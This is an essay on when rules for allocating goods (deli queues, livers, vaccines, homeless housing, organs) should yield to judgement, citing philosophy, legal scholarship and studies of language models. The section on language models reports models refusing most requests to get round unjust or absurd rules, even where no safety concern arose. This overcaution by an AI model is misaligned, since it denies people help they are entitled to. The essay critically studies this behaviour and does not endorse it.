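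- A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases where its justification does not apply. A customer who has waited, paid and received the wrong sandwich is the latest arrival when he brings it back. Sending him to the end of the queue would make him wait twice for one lunch.
- A rule is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases where its justification does apply. A man who pays a student to hold his place overnight is served in perfect order, although he has bought an advantage over people whose claims are as good as his.

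Adding an exception for anyone who has already waited would help the man with the wrong sandwich. But it would also let a customer who has finished lunch go to the front to buy a soda, which most people would probably not accept.

Schauer thought that having rules at all means accepting some bad results. If the cashier drops the rule whenever it fails to serve its purpose, she is following the purpose, and the rule makes no difference to what she does. But sticking to the rule lets customers predict when they will be served and saves the cashier time. It also keeps decisions away from people who would make them badly, so the case for a strict rule weakens as the allocator's judgement improves.

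In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart described a different problem, which he called open texture. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes roller skates. The words "first come" have doubtful cases too. Suppose a doctor posts a referral in March and the hospital opens the envelope in May. We know all the dates, but it is still unclear which one counts as when the patient "came".

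*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's two reasons why lawmakers cannot write rules that settle every case: our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". People who kept waiting lists on paper did not foresee an online form that a thousand applicants would submit in the same second. They also had not needed to decide whether the list was meant to reward patience or just to keep order. Hart thought that in such cases a judge has to weigh the competing interests and choose.

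In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle proposed a remedy for over-inclusive laws. Laws are general, he wrote, but on some matters no general statement is always correct. Equity means correcting the law where its generality makes it wrong, by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

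Equity works well for the diabetic customer, because the deli's owner clearly wouldn't have wanted her to collapse in the queue. It is less helpful if the owner would have been unsure, or if a committee wrote the rule and its members disagreed. Sometimes whoever wrote the rule accepted the bad results deliberately. A hospital might rank patients by waiting time so that no doctor has to compare the value of their lives. A doctor who moved a sicker patient up the list would be undoing the hospital's choice.

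### What people accept as a reason to jump the queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied which exceptions to a rule people allow. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and said whether various people could go to the front. The study used 25 cases in all.

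Participants rarely agreed completely, and the share who accepted an exception varied widely from case to case. The researchers considered a simple amendment to the rule, letting people skip the queue if they do not want the main thing it is for, but it did not fit the answers. It would allow the man who needs a spoon but not the one who wants a sandwich. Jin and colleagues, who used the same data, report that 88 per cent of respondents would let the diabetic customer order at once, but only 5 per cent would let an airport passenger go first because her flight leaves in three hours. Both want the main service and neither has already waited, so a rule that uses only these two features cannot treat them differently.

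Awad and colleagues also infer from the divided answers that people were not following a simple rule, but this inference is weaker. If 60 per cent of people never allowed queue-jumping and 40 per cent always allowed it for spoons, answers about spoons would be divided even though everybody followed a simple rule. The comparison between the diabetic and the passenger is better evidence, but it rules out only the short rules the researchers tried. A rule that mentioned urgent medical need would handle both cases.

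Participants also rated how much better or worse off each case would leave the queue-jumper and the people at the front, middle and back of the queue, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Of these ratings, the last was the most closely related to whether people accepted the exception. Philosophers call this reasoning universalisation. It explains why cutting in for a glass of tap water seems different from cutting in for a soda, even if both take the cashier ten seconds. If anyone could cut in to buy a drink, the queue would barely function.

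But the cashier must decide what counts as the same situation. The diabetic customer is both hungry and about to faint from low blood sugar. The queue would collapse if everyone who was hungry went first, but very little would change if everyone about to faint from low blood sugar went first. Universalisation therefore gives a sensible answer only after somebody has chosen the relevant description.

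Hooker discusses a related test from Gert, under which someone breaks a rule impartially only if they are willing for everyone to know that such violations are allowed. A passenger who wants an exception just for herself would fail. Hooker doubts that the test is enough, because people can sincerely support a public rule that happens to suit them. For example, someone who is always late for flights would gladly let all late passengers go first.

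### How language models handled the exceptions

Jin and colleagues tested language models on the queue cases and on others about a neighbour's property and a summer camp's swimming pool. A model had to predict whether most people would allow the rule to be broken in each of 148 cases. The table includes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Delphi++, which was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements and about 200,000 further situations.

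| | Correct predictions | Share of errors that kept the rule when most people would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbidding the exception | 61% | 100% |
| Delphi++ | 62% | 77% |
| InstructGPT | 64% | 99% |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 66% | 67% |

InstructGPT was barely more accurate than a program that always answered no. In 79 per cent of its explanations, it quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It did especially badly on questions about a rule's purpose, answering 40 per cent correctly, against 37 per cent for random guessing.

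The guiding questions followed the way people seem to reason. They covered the purpose of the rule, whether the exception would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, and they came before the request for a verdict. The overall improvement was small, but it was larger for queues, where a score combining performance on both kinds of answer rose from 42 to 62 out of 100.

These results describe models from 2022. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 later models on scenarios in which they could keep or break a rule. In the plain version, 19 of them leaned towards keeping it, and most developers' newer models did so more strongly than their older ones. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, most models moved towards breaking the rule. Recent models therefore respond to circumstances, but these may not be the right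 ones. A cashier who is swayed as easily by a friend's request as by a medical emergency has not understood what the exceptions are for.

A model may also recognise an exception but not act on it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help users get round rules that there was good reason to break. The rules came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, or had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule, but they usually still did not help.

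Pattison and Manuali regard these refusals as failures of moral reasoning. Some may be more defensible, since a cashier can see that a customer is shaking, while a chatbot has only the user's word for it. But the models also refused requests that raised no separate safety concern, and one would expect a good judge to distinguish these from dangerous ones.

### The argument that no list of rules is complete

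If John McDowell is right, the deli's owner could never list enough exceptions. His argument in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) is the best-known case for uncodifiability, the thesis that no finite set of rules captures what a competent moral judge would decide.

1. However detailed a set of rules is, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically strikes a competent judge as wrong.
2. The judge need not have changed her mind in these cases. The rules had failed to capture what she thought all along.
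3. So no set of rules captures what she knows.

Suppose the owner adds exceptions for wrong orders, dropped spoons and medical emergencies. Then a customer starts skipping breakfast so that he will feel faint at noon and qualify for the medical exception. The cashier has never thought about this, but she sees at once that he differs from the diabetic woman.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is a prediction. A critic can say that the owner's list is unfinished and that one more clause would deal with the man who skips breakfast. McDowell thinks critics resist his conclusion because they assume that a person can judge consistently only if some rule guides her. He challenges this assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way.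 The teacher can explain "add two" with a further rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that as well. Even in arithmetic, people agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that judgement without a rule must be arbitrary. But it does not support the first premise. A pupil can misread even a fully codifiable rule like "add two", so misreading a rule doesn't show that the rule is incomplete.

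Jonathan Dancy's particularism, which he set out most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), starts from how reasons work.

1. For a moral principle to be true, the feature it mentions must count in the same direction in every case.
2. Whether a feature counts as a reason, and in which direction, depends on what else is true of the case.
3. So sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of such principles.

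In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you. If I find out that you stole it from a library, I may have no reason to give it back to you at all. Similarly, having waited longest is normally a reason to be served next, but not for a man who got his place by pushing a child out of it.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied that principles can allow for this. We could say that waiting longest counts in a person's favour unless he took his place unfairly. The principle is then true in both cases, even though waiting matters in only one of them. To resist this reply, Dancy has to say that the list of "unless" clauses never ends. He then needs something very like McDowell's first premise, so the second argument doesn't give much independent support to the first.

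Hooker suggests that philosophers who find rules too crude could accept hedged principles instead, such as "Serve people in order of arrival unless there is a good reason not to." This principle is hard to disagree with, but a cashier applying it still has to decide what counts as a good reason.

### Must there be a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that particularism cannot explain how anyone learns to make moral judgements.

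1. People learn words such as "right" and "fair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and often agree.
2. They could not do this unless the examples had something in common, in the facts that we can describe without using moral words.
3. So there is a pattern in those facts, and people who use the words competently have picked it up.

Most children meet only a few dozen exceptions to queuing. If those exceptions had no pattern, children couldn't use the cases of the spoon and the wrong sandwich to work out what to do about a man at the back of the bathroom queue who is about to be sick.

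A particularist can answer that the examples have something in common: it would be unfair to make these people wait. Someone who lacked the idea of fairness might see no similarity between them, just as someone with no sense of humour might see nothing in common between funny jokes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can ask how anyone acquires the idea of fairness, since a child has only the describable facts to learn from. I think this is a strong reply, but the pattern need not be short enough for anyone to state. English speakers recognise grammatical sentences without being able to write down the grammar. Acceptable exceptions could likewise follow a pattern even if the owner could not write a useful list of them.

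Generalists, who think morality does depend on principles, also have a practical argument. In *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000), Hooker argues that people need to know what others will do. If a committed particularist promises to help with your harvest next month, she can tell you now only that she will do whatever she has most reason to do on the day. You can rely more on someone who accepts that promises are binding. Shared principles give everyone this assurance, even strangers.

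A particularist could reply that she gives great weight to other people's reliance on her, which makes her fairly predictable. That may satisfy her friends, but it is less reassuring to a stranger, or to an applicant who has never dealt with an agency before. But Hooker's argument does not show that the list of exceptions can be completed. Like Schauer, he gives a reason to accept some bad results for the sake of predictability. His own moral code also lets people break ordinary rules to prevent disasters. The diabetic woman would therefore get her sugar, and someone would have to judge what counts as a disaster.

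Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way to decide when an artificial agent should look beyond a rule. They treat a rule as the stored result of a bargain that the people affected would have made. The agent can apply the stored rule or simulate a new bargain for the case at hand, which takes more effort. One way to measure the value of an arrangement is to multiply together each person's gains from it, compared with having no agreement. The agent should choose the method with the highest expected value after accounting for the effort it takes.

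Suppose a strict queue gives each of two regular customers a gain of 10, and a queue with the exceptions they would negotiate gives each of them 12. Multiplying the two customers' gains gives 100 for the strict queue and 144 for the queue with exceptions. If the strict rule takes no effort to apply and working out the exceptions takes effort equivalent to 20, the agent should work them out, because 144 − 20 is 124, which is more than 100. If working them out takes effort equivalent to 60, the agent should keep to the strict rule, because 144 − 60 is only 84.

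This explains why a cashier can serve most people by order of arrival without thinking and still stop for an emergency. But the agent has to estimate the value of simulating a bargain before doing so, which requires noticing that the case is unusual. If it relies on another rule for this, that rule may also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive.

### Can a machine do what nobody can codify?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that it does not consist in following a list of rules. A machine can only follow the rules its programmers give it, they argued, so it cannot replicate human moral judgement. If the argument is sound, it applies equally to a machine that allocates flats or hospital beds.

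Whether McDowell's argument is sound depends on what it means to codify judgement. The argument is plausible if codifying means writing down moral rules that a person with no moral understanding could apply correctly. But nobody gives a language model such a list. The model learns from an enormous number of examples, and its developers could not state the rules it follows.

Codifying judgement could also mean expressing it in any finite set of instructions that a computer can run. A trained model is codified in this sense, since it consists of a long list of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. The argument would then work only if no finite computation could match a good judge. McDowell's cases show only that the rules people can state keep failing, which is compatible with a pattern too complicated to state. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is such a pattern,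 and a machine that learns from cases might find it.

It might also find the wrong pattern, because many patterns fit any limited set of examples. Jin and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT gave similar verdicts to cases with similar wording. The correlation was only 0.19 across all their cases, but 0.90 for the bathroom queue, where the model may have been responding more to the wording than to the situation. Even a correct prediction of what most people would say may not be a good judgement. The participants in these studies all lived in the United States, and most of them could be wrong.

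Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had another argument, which does not depend on codifiability. They claimed that even a machine that always reached the right verdict would not act for the right reasons, because it could not appreciate the moral considerations behind the verdict. Reasons matter in allocation too, although they may seem to matter less than in killing, since the diabetic woman gets her sugar either way. On Hooker's account, Ivan failed to apply his rule impartially because his liking for strong people guided him, even though every reward he gave was defensible. An artificial agent could fail in the same way. We can investigate this without settling whether machines appreciate anything, by changing a detail that ought not to matter, such as an applicant's name, and seeing whether the decision changes.

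### Equality in European law

Law offers a practical test of how much judgement a machine would have to replace. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, examines how European courts decide cases of indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

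Suppose a city offers its flats to the people who have been on its register longest. Nearly all recent immigrants will be near the bottom, so members of some ethnic groups might complain of indirect discrimination, and a court would have to decide several questions.

- It must choose whom to compare. The answer may differ depending on whether the comparison covers everyone in the city, everyone on the register or only families of a similar size.
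- It must decide how large a difference counts as a particular disadvantage.
- It must decide what evidence to accept, which may include statistics or simply common knowledge about who is likely to lose out.
- It must decide whether the city's reasons for using the register justify the disadvantage.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that European courts answer these questions case by case, without fixed thresholds. They call this contextual equality and conclude that nobody can turn it into an automatic test. European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, which gives developers in the United States a number to start from.

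Their conclusion is convincing if automating fairness means building in a test that guarantees a lawful result. It is less convincing as a claim about everything a machine could do, because a model trained on past judgments might predict new ones quite well. But a prediction would not settle the case, because courts have the legal authority to decide whether the city's reasons are good enough, and they may decide differently than they did in the past.

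The three researchers also see a role for statistics. They propose that developers report a standard measure, which a judge could use as evidence. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, among applicants who are similar in other relevant respects. Someone still has to decide which respects are relevant. If the city compares only people who have spent equal time on the register, the figures no longer show the disadvantage that immigrants were complaining about.

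### How models read written principles

Developers now train language models on written principles, so they depend on the models, or on the people who label the training data, to interpret those principles. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a clearly stated principle can still leave open which facts matter, how broadly it applies, and how much weight it has against other principles.

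He relies on work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who sorted training examples by whether the stated principles agreed on the better of two answers, conflicted, or did not help. A large portion fell into the last two groups. The labellers had to decide those cases by some other means, but the labels record only which answer they chose. If a model learns from such labels that the cashier should serve the diabetic woman first, we cannot tell whether the labeller put kindness above fairness or thought it was fair to serve her first.

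Much of this is Hart's idea of open texture applied to artificial agents. Razeghi adds that auditors often ask a model to choose between answers somebody else has written, whereas in use the model writes its own. It might ask the woman how urgent her need is or suggest that someone hand her a carton of juice. An audit that offered only "serve her" and "send her to the back" would miss these answers. Razeghi shows that the average harm in use can differ from the average harm in the audit by up to 2 × L × D. Here L is the largest possible harm from a single answer, and D measures how far the model's own answers differ from the audited ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1 and D is 0.1, the two averages could differ by as much as 0.2.

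Caputo compares models with judges, who also must apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee. Judges work from principles and precedents, and he finds a parallel to each in AI research. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers against written principles, resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should look for the principles that make the best sense of the law. Training on decided cases resembles Cass Sunstein's view that judges reason largely by analogy.

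Precedents can reduce open texture. If the cashier has served a diabetic customer first, her colleague has an example to follow when someone comes in having an asthma attack. But he still has to decide whether the two customers are alike in the way that matters. Courts also have safeguards that a chatbot may lack. A judge publishes her reasons, a higher court can overrule her, and later courts have to take account of her decision. Letting one user go first does not by itself bind a model in its next conversation.

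*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models read the same rule the same way twice. It used six judge models, which are language models that decide whether a conversation breaks a rule. The 57 rules were simplified from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Each model judged 500 conversations, once with all the rules together and once with each rule separately.

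The models found fewer violations when given the whole rulebook. Depending on the model, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant change, nearly always a decrease. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against regulated advice, it found that this broke the rule, but it found no violations when given all 57 rules.

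Liao and colleagues also counted how often a model's verdict on the whole rulebook conflicted with its verdicts on the separate rules. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of this increase may arise because the researchers count the rulebook as broken if any rule is broken, so more rules mean more chances to find a violation by mistake. If a model had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding a violation of each rule, it would wrongly fault a chatbot that had followed them all in 2 per cent of conversations with two rules and 44 per cent with 57. But this cannot explain why models judged the same individual rule more leniently when it was part of the rulebook.

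Reading a rule in light of the rules around it is sometimes reasonable. Lawyers do it deliberately, and a cashier should read "serve in order of arrival" differently if the next line is "call for help in an emergency". Liao and colleagues object that the models do it silently, and that it can weaken rules that developers meant to be absolute. The affected rules included one requiring a model to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user.

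Telling the models to go through every rule in turn made three more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better, reducing the conflict rate of one model, Google's Gemma 4, from 71 to 38 per cent, mainly by changing its verdicts on the whole rulebook to match its verdicts on the separate rules. The researchers point out that they could equally have trained it in the opposite direction, since consistency alone does not show which reading is correct.

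They also had a program rewrite the rulebook to make it less ambiguous. The two best versions removed the conflict in 18 and 21 per cent of new conversations and introduced one in about 4 per cent. Both versions included new rules about which rules take priority, and exemptions from some existing rules. The deli's owner could do the same by writing that emergencies come before order of arrival. The cashier would then know which rule takes priority, but would still have to decide whether a customer is having an emergency.

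## What happened when rules and officials shared out real goods?

A flawed queue rule at a deli makes someone wait a few extra minutes, but in hospitals and housing services a flawed rule can shorten people's lives by years. A rule may be flawed because it fails to achieve its aim or because the aim itself is doubtful. Officials who depart from such a rule may be correcting it, but they may also be favouring people they know or find easier to deal with.

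### Livers and the five-year limit

Until 2018 a British patient's chance of getting a liver depended partly on where she lived. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre then allocated them by patients' estimated need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the whole country. The aims, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, were to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

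According to the charity British Liver Trust, the NHS considered offering each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient who would live longest after the transplant, or to the patient who would gain the most extra life from it. The NHS chose the last rule, which would have put patient A first in the earlier hospital example. Waiting time does not count for most patients.

The Transplant Benefit Score is how much longer a patient can expect to live with the transplant than without it. A computer calculates it from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the ranking of patients changes with each liver.

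In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplantation did not get worse. The longer record is more mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 per cent of adults who joined the list in the three years before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent.

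The main complaint is that the score can disadvantage younger patients. It counts survival only over the next five years, because NHS Blood and Transplant had too little long-term data when it designed the scheme. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 2 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a man of 62 would live 1 year without and 12 with. She would gain 28 years and he would gain 11. But within the five-year limit she gains only 5 − 2 = 3 years and he gains 5 − 1 = 4, so he is offered the liver.

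Researchers found the same pattern when they applied the score to the records of 1,808 patients assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. The older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the usual clinical measures.

| Median prediction | Patients aged 25–49 | Patients aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
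| Survival with a transplant, within the five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The younger patients could expect to live many more years after the operation, but the score doesn't reflect this because of its five-year limit. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the researchers' conclusion that some older patients outrank much sicker younger ones, even when the older patients' disease is too mild to qualify them for the list.

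The predictions of survival without a transplant may also be wrong, because patients who receive a liver leave the waiting list and nobody sees how long they would have lived without one. But if the predictions are roughly right, the older patients also have a serious claim to a liver, because they will die sooner if they wait. After the scheme began, death rates on the list became equal across age groups.

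The score still fails to meet NHS Blood and Transplant's aim of gaining as many years of life as possible, because it leaves out most of the years a young patient would gain. A service that aimed to put the sickest first could defend many of the same decisions, but it would not need to predict survival after the transplant.

The way the scheme treated cancer patients is harder to defend, whichever aim it is judged by. Attia and colleagues examined the scheme's first three years, leaving out the months when Covid suspended it. Patients with liver cancer rarely received offers of a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

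To find out why, Attia and colleagues added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. Adding cancer made a patient less likely to be offered a liver, because the model predicted that cancer would help the patient survive without a transplant. This may be because doctors put many cancer patients on the waiting list while their livers still work fairly well. The records would then show these patients surviving longer, even though the cancer itself did not help them.

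A patient's quality of life does not affect the score either. One woman who gave a testimonial in the joint statement had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep, hold down a job or do basic tasks at home. She waited two years for a transplant. Patients like her, whose illness fits neither of the main categories, have a separate list based on waiting time, called the variant syndrome pathway. A lottery gives this list a 10 per cent chance of getting each liver. Of the 4,910 livers that reached the lottery in the first seven and a half years, excluding the Covid suspension, 491 went to the variant list.

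Doctors also still allocate some livers at their own discretion, alongside the score. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft review of the scheme in September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins before middle age. The charity wanted doctors to keep choosing until a new score had proved fair. The doctors' choices corrected a known fault in the rule, but they also made a patient's chances depend partly on her centre again.

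Repairing the score has been slow. When staff tried to update its estimates in 2021, they got some unexpected results and changed the years of data behind the baseline, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). The new estimates came into use in October 2022. In May 2023, after committee discussions, the organisation removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant. This decision took judgement, but it changed the rule for everyone rather than for one patient.

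NHS Blood and Transplant also adjusted the score for cancer patients, but in April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked. PSC Support complained that other agreed changes had not been made after more than five years. The draft review recommended adopting a needs-based score, creating an appeals process, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. The review was complete by December 2025, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

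### Stanford's first vaccines

Stanford's hospitals made a cruder mistake in December 2020, when they had 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine for their first round and far more than 5,000 staff. A committee wrote a formula to rank employees. Caroline Chen reported for ProPublica, in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), that the formula chose seven of the hospitals' more than 1,300 residents. Residents are qualified doctors in specialist training, and many were treating Covid patients every day.

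Eileen Guo and Karen Hao described the formula in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors* (2020). An employee could score up to 3.48 points from three sources.

- Age added points steadily, with a bonus for people over 65 or under 25.
- Job added the most points, depending on how common Covid had been among people in the same role and department.
- State health guidelines added points for groups that California wanted hospitals to protect early.

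Most residents were too old for the youth bonus and too young to score highly on age. Because they rotate between departments, the records listed no fixed department for them, and they lost the points awarded for where they worked. The formula did not account for whether an employee treated Covid patients. An employee's infection raised their colleagues' scores by the same amount whether they had caught the virus at a family party or on a ward.

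The aim was reasonable, and California's guidelines put residents in the highest-priority group. The rule's fault was in the features meant to measure risk. Anyone who had counted the residents on the list before its release would have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing how the points worked.

Hospital leaders first blamed the algorithm, but it was a short formula that people had written by hand, without machine learning. Residents protested on 18 December. The leaders apologised and promised to change the plan.

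Residents complained that some faculty members on the list had been working from home since March, though nothing suggests that the committee wanted to favour senior staff. On Gert's definition, a formula can fail to be impartial between two groups without anyone intending it, because its results depend on a feature that separates them. In this case, the results depended on whether someone had a permanent place in the staff directory.

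### Seventeen points for a home

The VI-SPDAT was used for longer and had far more influence. American federal policy came to require homelessness services to rank people by vulnerability, and many services chose this questionnaire to do it. One attraction was its speed, and Pokharel and colleagues note in their study of language models that interviewers need very little training. In their data, the version for single adults has 35 questions and the one for families has 54.

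In the earlier 17-point edition, the questions for single adults fall into four sections. Housing history is worth up to 2 points, risks 4, social life and daily functioning 4, and health 6. The last point goes to people aged 60 or over. Most points depend on yes-or-no conditions, so someone who used emergency services four times in six months gets the same one point as someone who used them forty times. Someone with points for physical illness, drug or alcohol use, and mental illness gets one more for having all three.

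Adding points this way treats each condition as equally important and people with the same total as equally in need. Small errors can also change who gets housing. If a tired woman forgets to mention one of her four hospital visits, she may fall one point short of permanent supportive housing.

Errors of this size seem to be common. In *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, Molly Brown and colleagues (2018) studied the questionnaire in ordinary use. People often got different scores when they answered it again, and the score did not predict who would return to homeless services. The failure to predict returns is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks, because a high score is supposed to bring someone better housing, which makes a return less likely. The inconsistent scores are more damaging, because consistency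 is the main advantage of using a rule.

The evidence on race comes mainly from comparing assessment scores. In *Coordinated Entry Systems* (2019), Catriona Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. White people scored higher on average than people of colour, which gave them a better chance of supportive housing. Race was related to answers in 11 of the 16 groups of questions they examined, usually in a way that raised white people's scores.

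A difference in average scores does not prove bias, because two groups may differ in need, and these data contained no independent measure of need. But several questions could bias the scores. Some require people to tell a stranger about drug use, mental illness or being exploited, and those who distrust officials have good reason to answer no. Others count hospital visits, which people may avoid even when ill.

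A questionnaire that awards most of its points for illness and risky circumstances also misses other kinds of need. Someone who is homeless because he was evicted and cannot find a landlord who will take him may need a flat as much as someone with three illnesses, but he will rank low however honestly he answers. If racial discrimination explains why more black people are in his position, better interviewers would not remove the difference in scores.

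OrgCode announced in 2021 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. Allegheny County had already replaced it with the predictive model, and other places have been developing their own tools. Staff who had the scores did not simply follow them. Pokharel and colleagues found that the scores poorly predicted which services caseworkers in St. Louis assigned, though they predicted better than the language models the study tested.

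### What St. Louis caseworkers did without a score

Caseworkers in St. Louis had no formula before the questionnaire arrived. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied how these caseworkers made decisions, using records from 2007 to 2014. The records cover more than 12,000 households, with 34 features for each, such as age, monthly income and the number of calls to the city's hotline.

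To separate routine decisions from discretionary ones, the researchers first had a program look for short decision trees, chains of at most four yes-or-no questions, that would reproduce the caseworkers' choices. One rule assigned transitional housing to households headed by men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less, if they had called the hotline before or were under 23. Another assigned it to households headed by women under 19.

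Given one household that received transitional housing and one that did not, the short tree ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time. For emergency shelter, the figure was 76 per cent. A much more complicated model reached 94 per cent for transitional housing and 95 per cent for emergency shelter, so the caseworkers' choices followed patterns that the tree's four questions could not capture.

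For 3,065 of 12,546 households, nearly a quarter, the actual decision differed from what the short trees predicted. Pokharel and colleagues treated these decisions as discretionary. They concentrated on 688 households that received transitional housing when the trees predicted a shelter, and 749 that went to a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing.

They then compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size that had the same predicted service. They used two measures. One was an imitation of the VI-SPDAT score, built from the data available. The other was the benefit of transitional housing, which they defined as

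benefit = P(return to homelessness after a shelter) − P(return to homelessness after transitional housing).

If a household has a 50 per cent chance of returning after staying in a shelter and a 30 per cent chance after transitional housing, the benefit of transitional housing is 20 percentage points. The researchers estimated these chances with a statistical model, and the caseworkers never saw the estimates.

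| | Moved up to transitional housing | Moved down to a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 688 | 749 |
| Vulnerability, compared with random groups | Lower | Lower |
| Estimated benefit, compared with random groups | Higher | No significant difference |

The households that caseworkers moved up stood to gain more than a random selection would have, which is the best evidence in these cases that discretion can do some good. But the households they moved down stood to gain close to the average amount, when moving down those with the least to gain would have made the best use of the places.

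Whether the caseworkers' discretion was useful also depends on the aim. They improved on the short rules if the aim was to help the households that would benefit most. But the households that moved up were less vulnerable than the average household the trees would have sent to a shelter, so the caseworkers may have made the allocation worse by the standard of greatest need, which federal policy later adopted.

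The estimates are also open to doubt. Caseworkers meet people and notice things that are never recorded in a database. If they gave transitional housing to people who seemed determined to keep a home, those people might have done well anywhere, and the model could overestimate the housing's effect. The label "discretionary" is partly a result of the method. The decision trees stop at four questions, so a caseworker following a rule with six would seem to be using discretion.

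Pokharel and colleagues argue that the complicated model's accuracy eases worries about arbitrary treatment. It does show that the caseworkers' decisions followed a pattern, but consistent decisions can still be biased, and the short rules do treat men and women differently. The researchers suggest that this may reflect men's higher rates of disability, mental illness or drug and alcohol use. If so, sex was a proxy for need, and a woman with the same problems could have lost a place because of her sex.

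### Organs offered out of sequence

American officials increasingly depart from the ranked lists that are meant to decide who is offered a donated organ. When a kidney becomes available from a deceased donor, a computer ranks the compatible patients, and a regional procurement organisation is supposed to offer the kidney to each patient's hospital in that order. Skipping patients on the list is called allocation out of sequence.

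Federal regulations allow a hospital to transplant an organ into any suitable patient if nobody would otherwise use it. This is because a kidney deteriorates while officials telephone hospitals, and surgeons often refuse one from an old or sick donor. If each offer has a 1 in 50 chance of being accepted, officials need to make 50 offers on average to place the kidney. They may save it by going straight to a hospital that usually accepts such organs.

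Skipping patients on organ waiting lists was meant to be an exception, but it has become common. In *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (2025), Brian Rosenthal and colleagues at *The New York Times* found that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20 per cent of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the rate a few years earlier. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped. Skipping may not have caused all of those deaths, because some patients' doctors would have refused the organ and other patients might have died after a transplant.

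Procurement organisations say they are avoiding waste, and they have had more organs that are hard to place. In 2021, new rules widened the area in which they must offer kidneys, so they had more hospitals to contact. At the same time, the government began to judge them partly by how many organs reached patients, and those that perform poorly could lose their territory in 2026. This pressure gives them a reason to prefer hospitals that accept organs quickly.

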